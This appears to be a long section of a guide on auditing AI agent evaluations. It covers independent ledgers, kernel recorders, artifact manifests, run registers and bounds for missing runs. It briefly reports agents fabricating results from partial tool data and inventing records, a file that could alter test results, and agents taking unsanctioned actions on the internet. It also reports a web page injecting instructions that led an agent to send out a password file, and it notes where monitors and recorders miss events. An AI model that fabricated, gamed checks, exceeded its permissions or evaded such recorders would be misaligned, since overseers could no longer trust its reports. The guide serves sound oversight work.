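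The people who run the sandbox are harder to guard against, because they control the database and could rewrite the ledger along with the logs. The model provider may have its own copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the three-harness test, and each one matched the ledger byte for byte. Repeating the comparison with the provider's copies gave the same findings for all 84 runs.

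This worked less well for cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies as a stream. The provider returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. Every copy matched, but about a quarter of the calls had no outside confirmation.

The researchers requested each copy by its identifier within a day of the run. These copies confirm the calls in the ledger, but they would not reveal a call that the operator had deleted from both the ledger and the list of identifiers. To rule this out, a reviewer would need the provider's own complete list of the account's calls. The provider's copies also contain nothing about processes or files, so a dishonest operator could still alter the exit codes.

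### Cost and limits

The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. The ledger needs 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checks, because it holds one copy of the log plus a few other entries. The ledger the researchers stored was 2.78 times the size of the logs, because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program kept every version.

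The ledger has these limits:

- **Final tool outputs.** The model never receives the last output of a run, so the proxy has no copy of it. The observer logs only the exit code of the process that produced it.
- **Prompts.** The harness writes the prompts itself, and the ledger can't show whether they match what the user asked for. The reverse check skips them, so it would not report an invented one.
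- **Very short units.** The program ignores text of fewer than 20 characters. In the DeepSeek runs, this excluded a few complete commands that read a short file.
- **Short tasks.** Every run lasted at most seven minutes. Nobody has tested the method on a run that lasts for hours, with repeated compaction and dozens of sub-agents.

One research team designed the ledger, made the alterations and ran the tests, using five harnesses and 14 tasks. The team registered its predictions in advance and published the ones that failed, including 11 of the 59 for the later experiments. That makes selective reporting less likely, but another team still needs to repeat the tests with other harnesses.

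### Other places to keep a second record

Developers can also record events in the operating system, at the network's edge or in the systems that the agent uses. The table compares these options for a reviewer who already has the harness's log.

| Second record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | Processes and files, and in some tools network connections and model traffic | Events outside the tool's scope, and the purpose of an action |
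| Final databases and files | Lasting changes made by the agent | Actions that only read data, and changes the agent later undid |
| Network gateway | Connections that pass through it | Actions inside the sandbox, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Provider's bill | Total model use charged to the account | Tool actions, and usually which calls make up the total |

### Watching from the kernel

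A recorder in the kernel doesn't depend on the harness to report what its tools did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, to log an agent's processes, file access and network connections. It also reads the model traffic as plain text in the harness's encryption library, so the developer doesn't have to change the harness or add a proxy.

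AgentSight then tries to match each action to the model reply that led to it. It checks whether the action came from the agent's own processes or ones they started, whether it occurred within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether the same file names or commands appear in the reply and the action. In one case study, a web page tricked an agent into sending a password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the page to the transfer, and a language model identified the attack from the log.

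The tool slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. But Zheng and colleagues used only case studies to test whether it could detect problems, and they did not measure what share of events it captured. They expect full coverage because they think the agent cannot avoid making system calls. A reviewer should still ask for the tool's counts of dropped events and check that it supports the harness's encryption library.

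AgentSight follows only the agent's own processes and their descendants, so it can miss some consequences of the agent's actions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and adds it to the system's schedule. An hour later the scheduler runs the script, which opens a network connection. The agent did not start the scheduler, so the connection falls outside AgentSight's scope.

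AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes the label to the processes and files that the exchange affects. When a scheduler later opened a labeled script, AgentLoupe could connect the scheduler's actions to the original exchange. It also marks model messages that it captured only in part, so a reader can tell when text is missing. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by at most 8%.

Bao and colleagues base their account of AgentSight's failure on how it works and leave a direct comparison to future research. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels miss a real connection or suggest a false one. For the repair tasks, the scheduling problem matters less if the developer deletes each sandbox immediately after the run, but an agent could still pass work to a program that was already running.

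In a related test, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a kernel recorder with Langfuse, which logs what an application reports about itself. An agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which a separate program then read. Langfuse's log ended before the separate program's actions, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole sequence in all 30 runs of each of four set-ups.

The researchers had chosen the sequence in advance, so the test shows that the method works on that sequence but not how often it would work in general. Agent-Warden does not record prompts or network connections, and it misses some less common ways of reading and writing files. It can also lose its labels when memory is short or the machine restarts. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not taken control of the kernel, because an agent that controlled the kernel could interfere with the recorder.

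A kernel recorder would help most in checking the claim that an agent did nothing destructive, because a harness may log only the name of a script that deleted files. Unless it also captured model traffic, it would be less useful for finding a reply that the harness rejected, because a rejected reply leads to no action in the sandbox.

### Evidence the agent can't change

Many evaluations are designed to collect evidence independent of the agent, which is easier to obtain than evidence independent of the harness. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, which tests whether agents stay within their permissions on 210 tasks. It hides its rules from the agents until the run is over and collects evidence from "channels that agents cannot manipulate or anticipate" instead of relying on the agents' final reports.

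But part of this evidence comes from the harness. HarnessAudit reads the tool calls of Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw from the session files these harnesses write, and converts them to a common format. If a harness failed to save a call, HarnessAudit would miss it, and the agent's safety score could be too high. Dai and colleagues did not test these three harnesses against their ledger, so it isn't known whether this happens.

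HarnessAudit uses the state that each run leaves behind as outside evidence. For most tasks, the agent's tools work on a database created for that run, and HarnessAudit saves the final version. For software tasks, it saves the agent's working folder. If an agent issued a refund and the harness left the call out of its log, the refund would still be in the saved database.

The final state of a database may not show that an agent read a record without permission. This is a serious gap for HarnessAudit because Liu and colleagues found that access to the wrong resources was a common violation. Liu and colleagues could close the gap by having the database log every query independently of the session files.

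### Gateways and bills

A network gateway is the most direct source for the claim that no run reached the internet, provided all traffic has to pass through it. It can log the time, destination and amount of data for each connection, even if the harness logs nothing. It can't show which instruction led to a connection, and sandboxes that share an address may be hard to tell apart.

If a provider bills for many more tokens than the harness's logs show, the logs may be missing some model calls. Comparing the two could expose a large omission, such as missing calls by the sub-agents that generated 89% of the tokens in the paper-writing run. It is much less likely to reveal that a few short replies are missing.

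Totals can also match because errors cancel out. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that charges for one call twice and leaves out another. If the calls cost the same, the total is correct and every receipt is genuine. The paper proposes TokenProv, in which the auditor matches each call that the provider accepted to exactly one receipt. The companies involved sign a record when they pass a call from one to the next. A company that kept its copy can submit it directly to the auditor, who can then identify a call that is missing from the bill.

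TokenProv covers only calls for which somebody kept such a signed record, which an ordinary bill doesn't include. Within that limit, it rejected all 1,600 false claims in the researchers' tests and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

The reviewer also can't recalculate a bill from the text in the logs, because providers charge for reasoning that they don't show to the user. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were reasoning. The provider counts these tokens itself. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines three methods for auditing such counts and concludes that they can discourage overcharging but can't guarantee an accurate bill. A bill can therefore give the reviewer a reason to look for missing calls, but it is weak evidence that none are missing.

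### A second record for the internet claim

For the 500 repair tasks, the developer could give each sandbox one network exit, with a proxy for model requests and a gateway for the package server. The worksheet listed the proxy and gateway logs, together with the firewall settings and tests, as the records for the internet claim. If those logs cover every run, have no gaps and contain no violation, and no traffic could bypass the proxy and gateway, the records support the claim that no run connected to the internet, which the harness's logs could not do.

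The developer has to set this up before the first run. If the 500 runs are over and only the harness recorded them, a reviewer can ask the model provider and the operators of the package server for any logs they still have. Those logs may contradict the claim, but they can't support it, because they wouldn't show connections to anywhere else.

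## Checking the files an agent produces

To confirm the 300 passes in the repair example, a reviewer needs the 300 patches the agent submitted and the test output for each one. A log of the agent's edits can't replace the patches, because a script can change a file without the new contents appearing in the log. The reviewer also has to make sure that the developer has handed over every file and that each one came from the right run.

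A full set of files can include some that don't match the recorded results. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of system prompts for particular professions, the researchers kept 420 agent runs but had saved only 393 transcripts on their own machines. They recovered 27 more from cloud storage, for a total of 420. Only 19 of the 27 had the same final text, token totals and number of turns as the saved results, so the study reports full transcripts for 412 runs.

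### Listing the expected files before the run

A harness usually makes a manifest, a list of files with a hash of each, when a run ends. The manifest can list only the files that exist at that point, so if the agent never saved its raw data, a reviewer can't tell from the manifest that the data is missing.

The developer should write a separate list of expected files before the run. For each file, the list needs a path, the step that should create it and a minimum standard for its contents. The list should also cover runs that end early. For example, a repair run that times out may have no patch, so the list could instead require a short file explaining why the patch is missing.

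The standard for contents matters because agents often deliver files that don't meet the task's requirements. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long bioinformatics analyses, the most common failure was submitting far more or far fewer results than required. This made up 25% to 71% of the classified failures, depending on the model and harness. For one model, Grok 4.3, another 20% were synthetic or placeholder output and 13% were missing answers. Checking that the answer file exists would have caught only the missing answers. Requiring a plausible number of rows would catch some of the others, but not invented data in the right format.

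The list can also require the agent to mark what it could not obtain. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes six runs that tried to recover 14 quantities from observations of the X-ray source Cygnus X-1. Two runs recovered all 14, and the other four reported the quantities they did not recover as "not measured". If those entries had been left blank, a reader could not have told whether the agent had failed to measure a value or the software had lost it.

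### Snapshots of the sandbox

To find out which files a run changed, the harness can take a snapshot of the sandbox before the agent starts and another after it stops. A simple snapshot lists every file's path, size and hash. Comparing the two lists gives the new, changed and deleted files. In HarnessAudit, Liu and colleagues take snapshots of the environment at both points so they can compare them.

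The second snapshot should come before grading, because the grader writes files too. Two snapshots still miss files that the agent created and deleted between them, as well as changes outside the folders they cover. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for auditing agents, which also logs changes to files in the agent's workspace. TRACE starts each run in a fresh temporary folder, so nobody can mistake a file left over from an earlier run for the agent's work.

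The program that collects the files also has to allow for what the agent may have put in the folder. For example, a symbolic link points to another file, and a program that follows the link could copy a file from somewhere else into the package. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that removes such links at the end of a run and logs each removal as tampering. The recorder then stores a hash of every evidence file. One of these files lists events the recorder dropped, so a reviewer can see some of the gaps in the package.

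A manifest has to link each hash to a file name. If somebody swapped the names of two patches, the set of hashes would stay the same, but each patch would appear to belong to the other task. As with a log's hashes, the developer should send the manifest's own hash to the reviewer when the run ends, so the reviewer can detect later changes.

### Matching files to logged actions

Suppose the developer adds a request to the SymPy task. The agent must also measure whether its repair slows down the tests, and hand over the individual timings and a table of averages. After the run, the reviewer compares the expected list, the log and the snapshots:

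| File | Expected | Logged action | Final snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired source file | Yes | Edit | Changed |
| submission.patch | Yes | Submission | New |
| conftest.py | No | None | New |
| time_tests.py | No | Write | Absent |
| averages.csv | Yes | Command that ran time_tests.py | New |
| timings.csv | Yes | None | Absent |

The reviewer has no questions about the first two files. The third, conftest.py, appeared during the run, but no logged action created it. The testing tool pytest automatically loads files with this name, and the code in them can change test results. A script the agent ran may have created the file, or the harness may have failed to log a tool call. A process log from outside the harness might show which program wrote it. Until the reviewer knows what the file does, the tests the agent ran are weak evidence. The official grade is more reliable if the grader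 applied the patch to a clean copy of the repository and the patch does not include conftest.py.

The log records a successful write of time_tests.py, but the file is missing from the snapshot. Perhaps the agent deleted it later, or wrote it to a folder that the snapshot didn't cover. The reviewer can probably rebuild the file from the log, because a call to a file-writing tool contains the text to write. This works only if the log kept the whole call and nothing changed the script afterwards. In *Scientific Agents*, the eight runs without full transcripts still have the first 4,000 characters of each tool call's arguments, which would preserve a short script but cut off a long one.

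The table of averages is present, and its hash matches the manifest. It lists average test times of 2.0 seconds before the repair and 1.9 seconds after it. But without timings.csv, the reviewer can't recalculate these averages or see how much the timings varied. Running the rebuilt script would produce new timings, perhaps on a different machine. Unless the original script printed each timing and the log contains that output, the reviewer can't tell whether the claim that the tests became 5% faster is true. The missing file doesn't affect whether the patch passes the tests.

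This comparison works best for files that the agent wrote with an editing tool. A single shell command can create hundreds of files without naming any of them. The reviewer can then connect those files to the command only by their timestamps or a process log.

A file can also match a logged action but have false contents. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of agents that judge other agents' work, describes a database task in which an agent analysed 12 employee records it had made up. The real tables contained about 240,000 current employees. One judge discovered this by counting the rows in the real tables. To test for confirmation bias, the researchers then gave a judge the same run with an added cue. This judge counted only the rows in the agent's tables, found 12 each time, and stopped. A reviewer should therefore compare results with the source data as well as with the agent's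 other files.

### What "complete" means in three standards

Archivists, researchers and software engineers already have standards for packages of files. These standards define "complete" differently, so an agent's files can meet one definition and fail another.

BagIt is a packaging format that libraries and archives use to store and transfer digital collections. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) defines a package as complete if it has the required parts, every file listed in its manifests is present, and every content file is listed in every content manifest. A package is valid if it is complete and every checksum matches its file. If one of the 300 patches is missing, or the package contains an unlisted content file, the package is incomplete. If all 300 patches are present and listed but one is damaged, the package is complete but not valid.

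BagIt has other features that suit large evaluations. A developer can record the total number of files and bytes for a quick first check, and can label a package "4 of 15", for example, so that the recipient knows how many to expect. A package can also have "holes", which are files that the recipient must download separately, such as a large container image. The recipient can't properly check the package for completeness until those files have arrived.

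BagIt measures completeness against the manifest, so if the developer lost 20 patches before making the manifest, the package could still be complete and valid. Kunze and colleagues also warn that the format protects against accidental damage but not against attackers.

*Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), ties its standard to the research results. Reviewers can award a badge to a paper whose artifacts are documented, consistent, complete and exercisable. "Documented" requires at least an inventory, and "consistent" means the artifacts helped to produce the paper's main results. "Complete" means the package includes, as far as possible, every component relevant to the paper. "Exercisable" means the scripts run and the data is accessible. The package in the SymPy example would not be complete because it lacks the raw timings, even if its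 files matched the manifest.

ACM allows authors to leave out proprietary components if they explain how to get them. This is a large exception for agents because the model is often proprietary. A package could meet ACM's definition even if the provider had since withdrawn the model, so nobody could run the agent again.

These definitions come from version 1.0 of ACM's policy. ACM later swapped the meanings of "results reproduced" and "results replicated" to match other fields, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Anyone relying on one of these badges should check which version of the policy applied.

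Neither BagIt nor ACM requires evidence of which run produced a file. Software engineers record this in provenance statements, often in a format called in-toto. SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, defines one in this format that identifies the output files by hash and lists the build platform, the user-supplied settings and, where known, the other files the build used. For the SymPy run, the output would be the patch, and the inputs would include the task, the agent's settings, the container image and the starting version of the repository.

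SLSA also has a field for byproducts, such as logs, that investigators may need later. It recommends listing intermediate files that would be hard to reproduce rather than every intermediate file. An agent may never make the same intermediate file twice, so developers should save more of them than they would for an ordinary software build.

SLSA's Build Level 3 requires the user-supplied settings to be complete, but the list of other inputs is still only "best effort". Version 1.0 of the format removed an earlier field for declaring completeness, so readers now have to infer it from the identity of the build platform. (The SLSA specification has since reached version 1.2.) For an agent evaluation, the platform is often the developer's own harness. The provenance statement then gives a precise account of where each file came from, but the reviewer has to trust the developer that the account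 is correct and complete.

### What the reviewer needs to recompute the grade

A patch alone isn't enough to recompute a grade, because the result also depends on the tests and the software around them. For each repair task, the package should include:

- the container image used for grading, identified by its hash, since somebody could later give the same name to a different image
- the version of the task, including the instructions, starting repository and tests
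- the version and settings of the grader
- the exact input that the grader received and its decision on each test
- the model identifier that the harness requested and the one that the provider reported.

TRACE records both identifiers because the name a researcher requests may not refer to a stable model, as Hagar points out. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that few systems record which model version produced which file, although providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If the two identifiers differ, the reviewer knows to ask which model the score belongs to, but matching identifiers don't rule out a change to the model by the provider.

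A reviewer can rerun unit tests on a patch without knowing which model wrote it. But if the grader is a language model, the package must also include the grader's model identifiers, prompt and full reply.

To explain a grade, the reviewer may need everything else that could have influenced the agent. TRACE pins the harness to one release, saves the experiment's settings as a versioned plan, and stops the harness from automatically loading instruction files from the researcher's computer. In Hagar's own experiment, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results, across 3,000 trials. When the agent's memory contained one sentence saying that the user liked a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. A reviewer without the memory file could not have explained the difference.

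### Regrading, replaying and rerunning

Reviewers can repeat an evaluation in the following ways, which answer different questions:

| Procedure | What happens again | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading | The grader processes the saved files | Does the grade follow from the files? |
| Replaying | Software repeats the recorded steps, using saved model replies | Do the recorded steps lead to the saved files? |
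| Rerunning | The agent attempts the task again, with new model replies | What does the agent do this time? |

Regrading usually takes the fewest resources, and it can correct mistakes in the original grading. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fixing this kind of error requires no new runs if the developer has saved the agent's outputs. A regrade may also differ from the original grade because the tests depend on timing or the grader is a language model, so a reviewer should repeat the regrade before concluding that the first grade was wrong.

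Replaying an agent's logged edits can reveal missing log entries. For the SymPy task, the reviewer would apply the edits in order to the starting repository and compare the resulting source file with the saved one. If they differ, the log may be missing an action that changed the source file.

NovaFabric automates a more complete version by running the recorded command again and supplying the stored model replies and some of the stored tool results. If the program makes a call that has no stored reply, or finishes without using one of the replies, the replay stops with an error by default. NovaFabric can't replay a tool result that the recorder saved only as a hash, because the original text is gone. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes the design without new experiments and leaves a fresh evaluation of tool replay to future work.

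Rerunning the agent is a new experiment, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili also stresses. The model may choose different steps, and the provider may have changed it in the meantime. A second attempt at the SymPy task therefore can't confirm or refute that the first one passed. Repeated runs are useful for estimating how often the agent succeeds.

A replay can also combine recorded and new behaviour, which helps when investigators want to know why a model did something. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 instances across 122 attempts in its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack.

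Researchers can study a question like this by recreating the situation and letting the model choose its actions again. This can show which details affect the model's behaviour, which would be hard to learn from the original logs. But the new actions wouldn't be evidence of what the agents did in July, so an account of the incident still has to rest on the records from that month.

### Files that rest on partial data

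A file can pass all of these checks and still be wrong because the agent's tool returned only part of the data. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose database contained 4,772 documents matching a request. The search tool could return at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". If the agent reported 20 matching documents, a reviewer who compared the report with the tool's output would find no error.

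Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how agents respond to tool failures. They wrote 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server, then inserted one of nine faults when the agent made a particular tool call. Some faults returned an error message, and others returned damaged or shortened data. Four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one.

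The researchers classed an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. An honest failure was one where the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The table shows some of the faults:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
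| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Partial data led to the most fabrication in all four models. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a broad term for this, since the agent added up real figures correctly. The rate for partial data may be an underestimate, because the fault had nothing to remove or distort in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

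The researchers kept the tool call the same and changed only what it returned, to test whether the returned content caused the fabrication. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that checked the agents' answers against the tool outputs. Its code looked for the reported values in those outputs and recalculated some totals, while a language model supervised the agent's steps. Across all faults, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, it fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version that used only code for the final check did not reduce it. A total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received, so the check does not flag it. The monitor also stepped in only after an error, and partial data caused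 none. It took no action in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent values didn't help with partial data either. The fabrication rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it, probably because the agents didn't know anything was missing.

The researchers inserted the faults, so these rates don't measure how often real tools return partial data. Newer models may notice the problem more often. But even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

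To catch such errors, the reviewer needs to know how much data the agent should have received. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* recommends that tools state whether a result is complete. For each dataset in the expected-file list, the developer can also record how many records the source held and how many reached the agent. In the document search, these would be 4,772 and 20, and a program could flag the difference without reading the agent's report. The source count has to come from a separate query made at the time of the run, because the database may change before the review.

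## Checking that every run is accounted for

Reviewers also need to compare the number of logs they received with the number of runs the developer started. If the developer hands over perfect logs for 470 of the 500 repair tasks, reviewers still can't tell from them what happened in the other 30 runs.

A benchmark that loses its difficult runs to crashes, provider errors or answers its software can't parse will overstate the agent's performance. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a benchmark of scientific agents that keeps the records of failed attempts for this reason.

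### The run register

A run register is a list of every planned attempt, which the developer writes before the first run starts. Each attempt gets an identifier and must end in one status from a fixed list, such as this one:

| Status | Meaning for a repair task |
|---|---|
| Passed | The required tests pass |
| Failed | A required test fails, or the agent submits nothing usable |
| Refused | The model declines the task, or the provider's safety filter stops it |
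| Timed out | The run reaches its limit on time, steps or tokens |
| Infrastructure error | The sandbox, network or provider fails before there is a result |
| Cancelled | Somebody stops the run or decides not to start it |

The harness has to assign each run an identifier before the run starts. If it assigned identifiers only when runs ended, a run that crashed might never get one, and the list would have no gap where that run should be.

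It helps to store the grade separately from the status, because a run that times out can still pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, grades whatever the agent had done when time ran out. In the paper's analysis, 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents on everyday, office and technical tasks in simulated systems, has a working register of its runs. The researchers planned 1,080 runs, with the same 72 combinations of task and condition for each of 15 models, so a missing combination is easy to find. A fixed rule assigns each run exactly one reason for ending. A run that ends because of the agent's behaviour, such as using up its token budget, counts as a result. After an infrastructure error, the developer repeats the run once and keeps both records. If a condition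 doesn't apply to a task, the register labels that combination "inapplicable" so that nobody mistakes it for a missing run. All 1,080 runs had a usable result.

A plan made in advance also settled which copy to keep when a handover between rented machines caused 11 runs to happen twice. The researchers kept the copy from the machine that an earlier table had assigned to the run. In eight of the pairs, the two machines had different driver versions, and in five of those eight, the copies differed in their score or in whether the agent had received a correction to the task. Choosing the copies afterwards could therefore have changed the results. The operator reports keeping the 11 unused copies, but the archive used for the analysis doesn't contain them.

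A developer who holds the only copy of a register can delete a row as easily as a log. The developer should therefore send the register to the reviewer before the first run, as with the checkpoints that protect a log. This doesn't prevent the developer from running all 500 tasks several times and registering only the last set, but the reviewer might find the extra runs in the model provider's own list of calls.

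### Matching the counts

With a register, the reviewer can follow the number of runs from the plan to the published score. Suppose the register for the repair tasks looks like this:

| Stage | Runs | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 500 | |
| Started | 496 | 4 that the developer cancelled beforehand |
| Finished | 482 | 14 that infrastructure errors stopped |
| Graded | 475 | 7 for which the grader crashed |
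| Reported | 470 | 5 with unreadable logs |

The four losses add up to the missing 30. The reviewer should match the run identifiers at each stage as well as the totals, because a run counted twice can offset a missing one and leave the total unchanged.

An honest count of runs can include many that were not used. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents try to make scientific programs run faster. For eight agents in the first version of the benchmark, the researchers list 768 runs that counted and 427 that did not. Failures of the provider's interface ended 215 of the 427, and infrastructure cancellations ended 108. Another 65 were eligible, but the researchers used only the three most recent runs for each agent and task. Without this list, a reader would see 768 results with no gaps and have no reason to suspect there were other runs.

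All these counts have to be of runs, not files, because one run can produce several files if the agent starts sub-agents or the harness restarts, and one file can cover several tasks. In *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, Bosch (2026) studied twelve weeks of records from one coding-agent deployment, including 41,495 transcript files. The records didn't establish that a file corresponded to one session or one task, so Bosch couldn't use the number of files to determine how many tasks the agent had attempted or how long they took.

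The time between a file's first and last events can overstate how long the agent worked. Bosch found 87 files that spanned more than eight hours, but only 41 still did after Bosch removed the longest gap between events from each file. Another log, called a claims ledger, had 28,055 rows, of which 27,938 came from an automatic retrieval function. The other 117 were of various kinds and didn't establish that the agent had completed any tasks correctly.

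These figures come from one deployment, so other systems may keep tidier records. For the repair tasks, the solution is to write the run's identifier into every log and artifact so that the reviewer can count identifiers instead of files.

### How evaluators treat runs without a result

Suppose an evaluation has four tasks. The agent gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two tasks in the denominator. The log lists two scored samples and one unscored sample, and records the crash separately as an error.

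By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, so a developer has to choose to continue without some results. If the developer allows errors in up to 10% of runs, an evaluation of 500 tasks could lose 50 results without failing. Inspect normally scores whatever the agent had produced when it refused, but the developer can change a setting to count refusals as errors. Inspect then leaves those refusals out of the denominator, which can raise the accuracy, unless the developer also sets it to score errors.

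Inspect's counts of scored and unscored samples can also omit grading failures. If the agent attempts a task twice, and the grader marks one attempt correct but fails to score the other, the default average is 1.0. According to UK AISI, Inspect then counts one scored sample and no unscored ones, although the results of the separate attempts still show the failure.

Other evaluators have different rules for missing or unscored runs. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, gives a missing run a score of zero. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) leaves unscored runs out of some analyses and reports how many planned runs were scored, which was 2,062 of 2,073 (99.5%) in its additional experiments. When it compares harnesses, it counts any unscored run as unsuccessful.

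The rule for counting stopped runs can change a score by several points. In the second version of Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs because it flagged them as cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as zero, which gave a score of 59.4%. The score would have been 65.6% if they had excluded the three runs, or 65.2% if they had used Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the same tasks instead.

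Liu and colleagues describe how others treat blocked runs. When a model refuses a task, Vals AI, a company that tests models, switches to another model. For one benchmark, it publishes two scores, one that includes the substitute's results and one that counts those tasks as failures. For an index it publishes, the company Artificial Analysis scores a run finished by a substitute model like any other run.

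These rules suit different purposes. A customer who wants to know how often the product will do the job should count a blocked run as a failure. A researcher studying the model's skill at optimising programs learns nothing about it from a run that a filter stopped, and may prefer to treat that run as missing. Publishing both scores, with the number of blocked runs, would serve both readers.

### The range of possible scores

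The developer's 63.8% leaves out 30 runs. If nobody knows what happened in them, they could all have failed or all have passed. With 300 known passes, the score for all 500 tasks therefore lies between:

- 300/500 = 60%, if all 30 failed
- 330/500 = 66%, if all 30 passed.

These are worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who developed them for incomplete data. The width of the range equals the share of planned runs that are missing, here 30/500, or 6 percentage points. *AGIBenchmark* planned to publish such bounds for any run that still had no score after its one repeat, but had no such runs.

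Now suppose a rival agent has a complete record and a score of 62%. The developer's agent could be anywhere from 2 points behind it to 4 points ahead, so the records don't show which agent passed more tasks, even though the rival appears to be behind. When both agents have missing runs, the reviewer compares each agent's lowest possible score with the other's highest. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of design work, does the same for quality scores with missing evidence.

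Dividing by 470 amounts to assuming that the 30 missing runs would have passed at the same rate as the others, giving about 19 more passes. The developer's agent would need at least 11 passes from those runs to finish ahead of the rival. It may well have achieved that, but the developer has to provide evidence.

The register can narrow the range. If the five runs with unreadable logs have valid grades and all five failed, the highest possible score drops to 325/500, or 65%. The developer could then resolve more of the unknown results by regrading the patches from the seven runs where the grader crashed and running the 18 tasks that never finished.

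The bounds account only for missing runs, so the true uncertainty is larger. When Liu and colleagues ran two agents three times each on Accelerate Bench, the agents' scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. A gap of less than two points between two agents' scores could easily disappear on a rerun, even with complete records.

Bounds are most useful when many runs are missing. Chauhan's benchmark gives agents observations from a simulated physical system and asks them to infer the law that governs it. Half of the 60 planned runs use a familiar law, such as gravity that weakens with the square of distance, and half use an altered one. At the time of writing, 22 runs had been graded, one had ended in an infrastructure failure, and 37 had not started. The laws that agents proposed predicted new data well enough in both graded runs with familiar laws and in 8 of the 20 with altered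 laws.

The pass rates of 100% for familiar laws and 40% for altered ones don't establish that altered laws are harder. Over the 30 planned runs of each kind, the pass rate could be anywhere from 7% to 100% for familiar laws and from 27% to 60% for altered ones, depending on how the missing runs turned out. Either kind could therefore have the higher pass rate. Chauhan reaches the same conclusion without computing these ranges, and doesn't claim that altered laws lowered the success rate.

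### Why losses are rarely random

Many causes of data loss also affect whether the agent succeeds, so leaving out missing runs can bias the results. Leaving them out would do little harm if they were a random sample of all the runs.

Difficult tasks tend to take longer, so their runs are more likely to be interrupted. If a sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, it will interrupt about 1% of one-hour runs but nearly 8% of eight-hour runs. If the interrupted runs are left out, the remaining runs will include too many short, easy ones.

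Weaker agents can also lose more runs than stronger ones. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs in their tests of Terminal-Bench were timeouts, and that the weakest agents timed out more often than they gave a wrong answer. An evaluator who discarded timeouts as unfinished would therefore help the weakest agents most.

The analysis of why agents fail includes timeouts but leaves out infrastructure failures, such as sandbox crashes and login errors. These infrastructure failures made up about 27% of the original runs. Excluding them makes sense in a study of the agents' own mistakes, but worst-case bounds for all the runs would be about 27 percentage points wide.

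Sometimes the losses depend on how the model formats its replies. In *AGIBenchmark*, 64 of the 72 runs by a small NVIDIA model ended because its last reply contained no tool call that the software could recognise. In 60 of these, the model had written a tool call in a format that the software didn't support. If the researchers had dropped all 64 as infrastructure errors, they would have judged the model on eight runs. They kept all 72 as the rule required, explained the cause, and published some of the combined results both with and without this model.

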